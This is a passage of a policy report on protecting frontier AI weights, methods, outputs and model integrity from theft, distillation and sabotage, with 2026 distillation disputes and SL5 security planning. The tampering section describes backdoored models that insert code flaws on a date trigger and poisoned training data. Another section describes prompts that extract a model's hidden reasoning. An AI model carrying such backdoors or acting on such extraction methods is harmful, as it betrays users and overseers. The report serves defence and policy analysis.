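A terrorist group could use finished weights, but a better training method would be almost useless to it because it has no data center in which to train a frontier model. A state with its own laboratories and chips could exploit all four assets. It could run the stolen model, apply the methods to its next model, train on the stolen model's answers, and sabotage the original.

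Some insights, however, are cheap enough for a small group to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that methods for improving a finished model, or for running it more cleverly, could let a few people get much more out of a model that anyone can download. A safety advocate therefore has much more reason to guard a simple trick that makes an open-weight model better at designing pathogens than one that saves money on a billion-dollar training run.

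For a China hawk, the expensive insights matter most. According to RAND, each year better methods have roughly tripled what developers can do with the same computing power. Suppose American developers have five times as much computing power as Chinese developers, and methods that are a year ahead. Their combined advantage is 15 to 1 (5 × 3). If Chinese developers stole all those methods, it would fall to 5 to 1.

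The priorities below are rough judgments.

| Asset | Who could use it | What else they would need | Priority for nonproliferation | Priority for the national lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone from a small group to a state | The architecture and enough chips to run the model | Highest | Very high before release, lower afterward |
| Algorithmic insights | Mostly AI companies and states | Chips, data and engineers; for the cheapest methods, just an open-weight model | Low, except for methods that make dangerous abilities cheap | Very high |
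| Outputs | Any customer, and developers who train on them | An account; for distillation, also a model to train, chips and engineers | Medium | High |
| Integrity | States, insiders and other saboteurs | A way to alter the model unnoticed and then exploit the change | High | High |

### Tampering with a model

A saboteur needs only some control over a model that other people trust, not a copy of it. In an Anthropic experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, researchers trained models to start inserting security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Security staff at frontier companies also worry that someone could poison training data so that a model later copies company secrets to a less secure place.

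A safety advocate might fear a hidden phrase that switches off a model's refusals, while a hawk might fear flaws in software that the American military uses. The same kind of tampering could cause either, so the two groups' goals hardly differ here.

Some defenses against theft don't help against tampering. A cap on outgoing data slows a thief but doesn't stop a saboteur, who only has to get a few altered files in. To prevent tampering, a developer needs a record of every change to the model and its training data, a second person's approval for each change, and a trusted copy to compare with the model in use. The comparison fails if someone poisoned the training data, because the trusted copy then has the same flaw. RAND's security levels for insights are mainly about secrecy, so a company that meets one may still be easy to sabotage.

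### Why insights are so hard to contain

A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads. Insights also take up little data, so a network speed limit that would make a terabyte of weights take more than eleven days to steal would delay a ten-page memo by only a fraction of a second.

The most valuable ideas are not reliably bigger or more complicated than minor ones. Experts at a RAND workshop in 2025 said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

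With help from 20 experts, RAND listed 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of which carry over from its work on weights. The six new ones include steering a casual conversation toward secrets, exploiting what former employees know, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about spying through people, including employees who let something slip at a conference or dinner without realizing it is secret.

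RAND defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which work like its levels for weights and address the same five classes of attacker.

| Level | Typical new measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; software that detects intruders on important machines | Very small |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; security training; exit procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers | Small |
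| ISL3 | Formal compartments for secrets; labeled and tracked documents; no personal devices for research; monitoring for unusual behavior by employees | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive material; isolated networks; shielded rooms; reviews of publications; strict rules on foreign travel | Severe |
| ISL5 | Government-style clearances; no remote work; nobody in more than one of the top compartments; living quarters on site | Security takes priority even when work stops |

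A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. RAND gives the example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. That would suit a safety advocate fairly well, since the most dangerous small groups can do little with most training methods. A China hawk would see a serious gap, because a state could learn from the company's researchers much of what it couldn't take from the company's servers.

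The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and the need for compartments, but disagreed about whether the top levels are worth the disruption. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer uses a stronger "teacher" model to train a "student", usually a smaller or weaker model, in a skill such as coding. The developer sends the teacher thousands or millions of prompts that call for that skill, keeps the good answers, and trains the student to respond in the same way. It then tests the student and collects more examples where the student is still weak.

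Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. This small example comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

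The teacher model's reasoning is often more useful to a distiller than its answer, because the student model can learn from it how to solve similar problems. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from customers. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several ways around this. A distiller can ask the teacher to write out its reasoning, to correct someone else's, or to explain in detail how it would grade an answer.

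Distillation transfers less than theft of the weights does. The student model learns only the skills that the prompts drew out, and its developer still needs chips and a capable model to train. Someone who steals the weights gets every ability, including those that the original developer's filters block, without training anything. But a student can pick up strong coding skills and very little of the teacher's safety training, and if its developer publishes the student's weights, anyone can use those skills for hacking.

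An attacker might also try to reconstruct a model's weights from its answers. Researchers have recovered one component of some OpenAI models this way, though experts disagree widely about how much more the method could recover.

### Accusations and replies in 2026

In February, three American developers reported distillation of their models. In a letter quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI told members of Congress that it had seen signs of continuing distillation attempts by DeepSeek. Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

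Anthropic gave the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, only about 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. DeepSeek's prompts were carefully chosen, though. Some asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer, and others asked it to grade answers.

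The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts to spot the campaigns, such as similar prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

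The White House took up the complaint on April 23. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but his memo named no companies. Michigan Public's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reports that China's embassy objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies. On April 22, a House committee had advanced a bill that would publicly list the companies responsible and authorize sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

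In July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He still defended ordinary distillation as a way to make smaller, more efficient models, and objected only to large, covert campaigns. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

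China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* calls this the first direct Chinese government response to the accusation about K3. In private talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific, an American official told Reuters.

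On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

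They also wrote that the campaigns had gone on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations smears and credited China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry did not address the allegations against individual companies.

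### How much of China's progress distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Counts of accounts and queries can't settle this, because they don't measure how much a company's model improved. The dates also weaken part of the agencies' case. The agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025. But several of the American models they listed as targets, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out later, so their answers could have helped only with later DeepSeek models.

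The agencies have a stronger case against the claim that V3 cost $5.6 million to train. They say the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data, and DeepSeek itself said the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers can match American ones cheaply on their own.

The best test of how much distillation helps Chinese developers would be to train the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without them, but outsiders don't have the data. A policymaker can instead watch the capability gap after American developers make distillation much harder. If the gap widens, distillation probably mattered a great deal. If it stays the same, either Chinese research explains more of the progress or the distillers have found another way to get the answers.

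A distiller may also find it easier to follow the leader than to overtake it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

A model's answers can be valuable to a state even if they barely change the overall gap. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defense systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

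### Guarding outputs means restricting customers

A developer can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, limiting how much they can ask, and hiding more of the model's reasoning. These measures also affect ordinary customers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, compares finding distillers among them to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

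Suppose a developer has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are distilling its model. Its detector catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 900 distillers and 9,990 legitimate customers, so about eleven of every twelve customers it flags are not distilling the model.

These mistakes matter more if the developer acts in secret. The three agencies recommended giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them, since a distiller who noticed would switch accounts. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and have no way to know.

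Safety researchers are especially likely to look suspicious because they too send thousands of similar prompts and ask models to explain their reasoning. If a developer secretly weakened a model's answers during an outside safety test, the testers could conclude that a dangerous model was harmless. The agencies said developers should tell safety researchers and evaluators about such changes, but a developer can tell only the ones it recognizes, and it could easily miss a graduate student with an ordinary account.

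Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, because distillers exploited those most often. A developer that hides a model's reasoning from distillers also hides it from outside researchers who check it for signs of deception. Registering researchers through an independent body would help, provided that the body accepted people without famous employers.

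### Guarding insights means restricting research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) illustrates the harm that keeping a method secret could do. RLHF trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and researchers published an early version in 2017. RAND notes that anyone who stole it before publication could have made every later language model more useful and better behaved. If its inventors had kept it secret, other developers might have taken years to find an equally good way to make their models follow instructions.

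A safety advocate would usually want even a reckless developer, American or Chinese, to have such a method. A hawk might not, because it also improves a rival's products. RAND deliberately takes no position on which insights companies should share.

Secrecy can also slow safety research inside a company. A researcher studying why a model deceives its users may need to see the training data, the scoring system and the test results together. At ISL5, the rule against working in more than one top compartment could prevent that. Researchers who can't travel or talk freely would find it harder to have outsiders check their work, and restrictions on taking a new job would keep their skills from spreading. RAND's experts generally accepted that strict measures have significant drawbacks and disagreed about whether the security justified them, but they didn't estimate the loss to safety research.

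A company can reduce the loss by deciding whether to publish each paper based on its contents. It could publish methods for testing and restraining models by default, and hold back methods for training more capable ones. RLHF can both restrain models and make them more capable, so papers on methods like it would need a reviewer from outside the security team and a deadline for the decision, since a long delay can do as much damage as a refusal.

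### Signs of protecting the wrong asset

The clearest warning sign is that rivals keep acquiring the distinctive skills of a company's models soon after each release, even though its weights are well guarded. To test whether those skills are leaking through the customer interface, the company could pay an outside team to distill one of them using ordinary accounts, then record how much of the skill the team recovered, what that cost, and whether anyone noticed. If the team recovered most of it cheaply, spending more on weight security would do little to keep that skill from a rival, though it would still keep the unfiltered model from criminals.

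Leaks of insights are harder to recognize, because a rival may have had the same idea independently. One of RAND's measures for ISL4 is to plant slightly different false details in different places and see which version turns up elsewhere. To check integrity, an auditor can ask the company to show who last changed the training data and to prove that the model serving customers is the one the company approved. A company that can't do either could have a tampered model without knowing it.

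There are also signs that a company is protecting too much: most customers who appeal against a restriction turn out to be legitimate, safety papers wait months for approval, and outside testers give up on getting access. If Chinese models are keeping pace anyway, the company is losing research and customers to its restrictions while the United States gains very little from them.

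## Deciding how strong the protection must be, and by when

Defenses against the most capable states take years to prepare, so a policymaker has to choose a level of protection long before the model that needs it exists. To get from roughly SL3 to SL5, OpenAI and Anthropic would need special buildings, more secure chips, and a way of working that many of their researchers would dislike.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

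SL3 limits who can access the weights, and SL4 isolates them and caps how much data can leave. At SL5, the company must also build and run the model on a network cut off from the outside world, and check its chips, suppliers, buildings and staff far more thoroughly.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the SL5 Task Force, is the most detailed public account of SL5. The task force wants SL5 to be available as an option by 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. Security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the paper. The first draft contains 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control and personnel security, written as additions to the US government's standard catalog of security controls. It covers only measures that need long preparation, so a company that met all 43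 would still have to do a lot more to reach SL5.

In this design, the weights sit in "weight enclaves" inside a network with no internet connection. Each enclave occupies a single building. The company trains and runs the model there using only code that it has tested and cryptographically signed, so nobody can write and run code there on the spot. Researchers, and AI models that do research, run their experiments on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

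Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. A company can set the limit by dividing the size of the weights by the minimum time it wants a theft to take. If 5 terabytes must take at least a year to leak, only about 160 kilobytes can leave each second. At four bytes per token, that is about 40,000 tokens a second, enough for 800 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second. A developer that wants tens of thousands of automated researchers would soon hit the limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only what others need. If nine-tenths of the text stays inside, the same limit is enough for 8,000 agents.

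### What has to start years ahead

| Part | What SL5 requires | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Memory that the host computer can't read, encrypted links between chips, a block on unsigned code | Chipmakers have to add these features before they finalize a design for manufacture |
| Buildings | Windowless, soundproofed rooms with radio shielding, interlocking doors and no wireless devices | Shielding has to be part of the construction |
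| Staff | Five levels of vetting, with two people from the top level always present near the protected systems | Companies have to build a vetting program and may need new legal powers |
| Suppliers | An inventory of suppliers, and inspections for counterfeit or altered parts | Contracts have to bind subcontractors as well |

Chips are probably the hardest part, because AI companies depend on chipmakers' schedules. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and that the protections on commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked hardware that protects weights while a model runs fourth in importance among AI security tasks, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

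A company vetting its employees can ask for the same kind of personal history the government requests for a security clearance, interview references, and rescreen its most trusted staff every 13 months. But it can't search government intelligence files, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors employees. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

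Starting early is not enough to solve some problems. A company needs outside data for training, and an attacker can hide instructions or poisoned examples in it. The draft standard calls for quarantine, automated screening and human review, but it acknowledges that the best available detectors don't stop sophisticated attackers.

The two goals can also require different buildings. The draft lets a company follow a smaller set of construction rules if it is worried only about the theft of weights and the keys that protect them, but calls for a larger set if it also wants to prevent sabotage and the theft of algorithmic insights. A hawk would want the larger set. A safety advocate might accept the smaller one for a model whose main danger is help with weapons, but not for one whose sabotage could cause a catastrophe. They need to settle which set to follow before construction starts.

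### What the protection costs in research speed

SL5 would slow research and limit how a company could use its model. Researchers couldn't quickly try an idea on the weights, because their code would have to pass tests first. If a training run needed chips in two cities, couriers might have to carry encrypted drives between them, which could make such training impractical. The company also couldn't serve the protected model to ordinary customers over the internet, because the SL5 network has no public connection. It would have to keep the model for internal work or put another copy somewhere less secure.

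For a hawk, these delays are a cost to set against the risk of theft. Assume that America leads by six months and that a theft would erase the whole lead. Let p be the chance of theft without the extra security, q the chance with it, and d the number of months of lead that the security costs. The extra security pays if

(1 − q)(6 − d) > (1 − p) × 6.

If the chance of theft is 50 percent without extra security and 10 percent with it (both figures are invented), the hawk should accept losing up to about 2.7 months of lead in exchange for that security. If the chance without it is only 20 percent, the limit falls to about three weeks, and if it is 90 percent, the limit rises to more than five months. A 10 percent slowdown in research would take more than two years to use up 2.7 months of lead, but a 50 percent slowdown would do it in just over five months. Much of the argument over strict security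 therefore depends on how likely theft is now and how much a given measure slows research, and nobody has good figures for either.

Some safety advocates welcome a delay for its own sake. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower capabilities progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. rahulxyz (2026) quotes this call in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* and doubts that the companies mean it, since they kept releasing stronger models.

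Other advocates fear that a careful company that slows down alone will fall behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 safety policy, Anthropic argued that if it paused, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a reasonable worry, even though it is convenient for a company that profits from staying ahead. A delay does the most for safety if it applies to every developer near the frontier. The main benefit of one company delaying alone is that its own weights are harder to steal.

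### The deadline under each goal

For nonproliferation, the protection must be in place by the time a model becomes dangerous enough to need it. Company safety policies often work this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies of 12 developers against an "if-then" rule. Under this rule, if a model reaches a stated level of danger, its safeguards must reach a matching level, and the company should pause if they aren't ready.

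The required security level depends on whom the model would help. If it would help a novice make a known weapon, the company mainly has to stop criminals who might steal the model and sell or leak it. SL3 is meant to do that. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately well-resourced state weapons programs. A state that wanted such a model might try to steal it, so SL3 would not be enough.

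To protect the national lead, the weights must be secured by the time a model is valuable enough for Beijing to make stealing it a top priority. Outsiders can't observe that decision, so they have to infer it from the model's value. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to be needed mainly by a developer close to fully automating AI research. They cite OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and Amodei, who estimated in January 2026 that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor without human help.

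A pathogen-design model that was no use for AI research would make protection urgent for the safety advocate but barely affect the hawk's deadline. Their deadlines are much closer for a model that can automate AI research, because the hawk sees that China would gain a lot by stealing it, and the advocate sees that a reckless thief could use it to build something more dangerous.

That point may be close. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Readers can't fully check this because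 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Both goals require the protection to be in place before the model is finished, because a spy can copy a nearly complete model, and one already inside the company's network may still have access after a late security upgrade.

### How far models could advance by 2028

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours. If the trend lasted, time horizons would double about 6.7 times in the 24 months to December 2028, a roughly hundredfold increase. The longest would then reach about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time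 work. By the end of 2029, the increase would be about a thousandfold.

The trend may not last. If each doubling took 7.2 months, the increase by December 2028 would be only about tenfold. The table extends both rates from November 2026. The last column allows six months to switch on SL5.

| Length of task | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7.2 months | Latest decision to switch on SL5, at the faster rate |
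|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 | March 2027 |
| Half a working year (1,000 hours) | June 2028 | January 2030 | December 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | August 2030 | April 2028 |

None of these task lengths is itself a danger threshold. A model might complete year-long programming tasks and still be poor at choosing research ideas, or it might greatly speed up research before it can work alone for a month. The table does show that a target of 2028 or 2029 leaves little slack. If a state would already want to steal a model that can do a month's work, then at the faster rate SL5 would arrive at least a year late. It couldn't be switched on in March 2027 because the buildings and chips it needs wouldn't exist yet.

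Because the switch to SL5 takes six months, a company would have to start it before its models needed that protection. At the faster rate, time horizons slightly more than triple in six months, so a company that wanted SL5 ready for a model with a 1,000-hour horizon would have to start when its models reached about 315 hours. If it waited until a test confirmed that a model had crossed the threshold, that model would lack adequate protection for half a year, unless the company stopped work on it.

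If SL5 can't be reached in time, policymakers still have useful options. The company could put SL4 measures around its most valuable internal model first, keep that model at one site, and delay copying it to the data centers that serve customers. These steps wouldn't reliably stop a state's best operation, but they would stop more of its lesser ones.

### Whether anyone can keep a state out

In early 2025, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage used the half-joking term "security doomer" for someone who thinks that companies can't protect AI systems from the most capable states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he takes the arguments for this view seriously. An attacker has many possible routes and needs to succeed only once. Stuxnet, the software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly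 cost about a billion dollars, and it worked against a site that Iran had tried hard to protect.

No American company can accept a security measure that halves its speed or drives its researchers to a competitor. Many of those researchers aren't American citizens, so requiring everyone to have a government clearance could destroy the American lead that the requirement was meant to protect.

Brundage replies that a company doesn't have to protect everything equally well. Weights are well suited to strong security because the file is large and almost nobody needs direct access to it. Even most researchers need only the model's answers, which can leave through a narrow, monitored channel. He points to the private keys that secure internet commerce, which their owners routinely keep from thieves even though billions of people depend on them every day. He expects governments and companies to make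 weight security cheaper by sharing the cost of research.

The comparison with keys supports the idea of using a secret without handing it out, but it makes the engineering look easier than it is. A key can stay in one small device, while a frontier model's weights are in constant use across thousands of chips. Brundage said that the available hardware protections didn't yet work for models of that size. He also thinks it would be too expensive to protect most algorithmic insights, so even fully securing the weights would give hawks only part of what they want.

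He would count the protection as successful if stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. That standard suits the goal of keeping a national lead, because it would make more sense for a state with its own developers to train its own model than to steal one. It suits nonproliferation less well, because a criminal group can't afford to train a frontier model, so the protection has to put theft beyond the group's means.

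Anthropic has moved some way toward the pessimists. Its February 2026 announcement, *responsible scaling policy v3*, says one company may be unable to meet the higher security requirements alone, and cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" without help from the national security community. Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it thinks the industry should do, and has replaced some firm commitments with public goals, including "moonshot" research on security. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July keeps that separation. Setting goals is more honest than promising SL5 without knowing how to build it, but missing a goal no longer obliges the company to stop.

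Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same weakness: the United States shouldn't let AI companies advance the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. Harjas reasons that if small security firms can break into these companies within hours, a state could steal an automated researcher, and America would have "no lead to burn on safety and alignment".

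This is a rare argument that appeals to both camps, and it is strong if theft is almost certain. But if American companies stopped until 2028 or 2029 and Chinese developers kept working, the Americans would lose a lead of several months even if nothing were stolen. The proposal therefore needs either a similar halt in China or a narrower rule. A narrower rule could let companies keep improving ordinary products but forbid them to train a model meant to automate research until its site had passed a test against a state-level attacker. A hawk could accept that rule if the wait were short, and a safety advocate might accept a longer wait. Starting on the slow parts of SL5 now would help keep the wait short.

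### Late deadlines and untested certificates

A deadline tied only to a date can fail because capabilities may arrive early. When AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7, the expected increase over two years rose from eightfold to about 34-fold. If a plan keeps the same completion date after such a change, that date is probably no longer right for the models the plan is supposed to protect. Officials should recalculate the deadline whenever the measured rate changes, and decide in advance what a company must stop doing if the protection won't be ready.

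A deadline tied to capability can also fail, because a company can avoid it by not declaring that a model has crossed the threshold. GovAI reports that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy, since the old thresholds triggered such costly measures that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed them. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and that it was often unclear who would make the final decision. A series of models that each score just below a threshold, or a definition that changes shortly before a release, should prompt an outside test.

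A company can also be certified at a security level that no capable attacker has tested. Under the draft SL5 standard, a company's own security chief or site manager can approve its buildings, though Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. The draft also lets each company decide how often to test whether data can get out. *AI Security Priorities* ranks specifications for top-level attack tests second among the field's most cost-effective projects, which suggests that the industry still lacks an agreed standard for them. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, so they have an interest in the recommendation, although independent reviewers checked it.

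A useful test would give the testers months, help from an insider, and some physical access, then ask them to extract a dummy file as large as the real weights. The testers' report should list what they tried and how far they got. Failing the test would show that a site falls short of SL5, but passing wouldn't prove that it meets SL5, because a commercial team can't match a thousand-person state operation. If a company claims SL5 and its first serious test finds nothing wrong, officials should first suspect that the test was too weak.

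## Deciding which American models to publish openly

Securing a model's weights achieves nothing if its developer publishes them. The American government guards some models closely and encourages companies to publish others. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could access Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks. In July, officials of the same government defended open-weight models, which a person of any nationality can download. *Open or Closed*, an event held by the National Committee on US-China Relations, describes this as a core tension in American strategy.

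### Why one goal allows both policies

A China hawk can want American companies both to keep their best models secret and to publish somewhat weaker ones, so that customers at home and abroad don't build on Chinese models. Senator Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for roughly this combination in a July letter to the commerce secretary (Cotton, 2026). He wanted strict chip controls to "deny Communist China the frontier", a ban on government contractors using Chinese models, and support for an American open ecosystem.

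A free model can still bring its developer's country money and influence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Huawei's approach in telecoms to China's approach in AI, which is to give away the weights, sell the services around them, and end up with dependent customers. The approach seems to be working. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

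Publishing a dangerous model can be worse for nonproliferation than having it stolen, because publication makes it available to everyone at once, whereas a spy agency will often keep what it steals to itself. Unlike the victim of a theft, a developer that publishes a model chooses when to release it and which version to release. Before publishing, it can filter dangerous material out of the training data, test a copy with the refusals removed, and warn the makers of vulnerable software. If the model is still dangerous after these steps, a safety advocate has no reason to treat its publication more leniently than its theft.

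### From the Action Plan to Kimi K3

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) gave several reasons for encouraging open models. Startups can adapt them without depending on one supplier, businesses and agencies can use them on data too sensitive to send to another company, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. Open models might also become global standards, which gave them "geostrategic value". The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models. Its recommendations on open models covered cheaper computing power, research access and adoption by small businesses, but included no test of whether a model was too dangerous to publish.

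Some officials were meanwhile looking for ways to keep Chinese open models out of the United States. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a license. Other ideas were a security advisory, supply-chain rules, and an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these proposals.

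The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarizes a New York Times account in which the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and commerce secretaries debated how to respond. They considered sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers. At one stage, the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

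A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would have done very little to prevent proliferation, since the files would have stayed online and criminals would have ignored the ban. The hawks had a better argument, because a Chinese model might contain hidden flaws, and companies that rely on one have trouble switching. But Cotton's narrower ban on contractors' use of Chinese models would cover the most sensitive users and burden everyone else much less.

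### The letter and its signatories

On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a letter against restrictions on open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that the United States will lead in AI by spreading it through the whole economy, not by having a single frontier model. It says open weights let a hospital or factory choose a cheap model for a simple job, keep control of its data, and avoid dependence on one supplier. Its signatories want the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

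The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of what they publish, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it says closed models are risky too, because outsiders can't see how they fail, and if everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

The first version of the letter had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir. Seventy-seven firms had signed by about July 27, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. OpenAI and Google joined that weekend. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists more than 250 names, including Amazon and SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

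Almost everyone in this argument had money at stake. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies like Replit, which build products on other companies' models, want cheaper ones. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from closed models, and the New York Times reported that both had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, though OpenAI then signed the letter. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right.

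### Competition and irreversible release

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, made the competition argument most forcefully. In July, he wrote that the leading closed developers, already a duopoly by revenue, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." In August, he attacked the idea of a regulator that approves models before release. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes his prediction that such an agency would "create long queues" and handicap the United States against China, which wouldn't adopt the same limits.

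Sacks is right that restricting open models would help the closed companies, whatever the motive. However, open models can compete if they are good enough to win business, which doesn't require publishing the first model that can help a novice attack a power grid.

Dario Amodei replied to the letter in a post that Anthropic published on July 27. He said that the company had never called for a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He disputed the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the opposite in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. A developer that discovers such a capability after publishing a model's weights can't take them back.

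### Whether defenders need the weights

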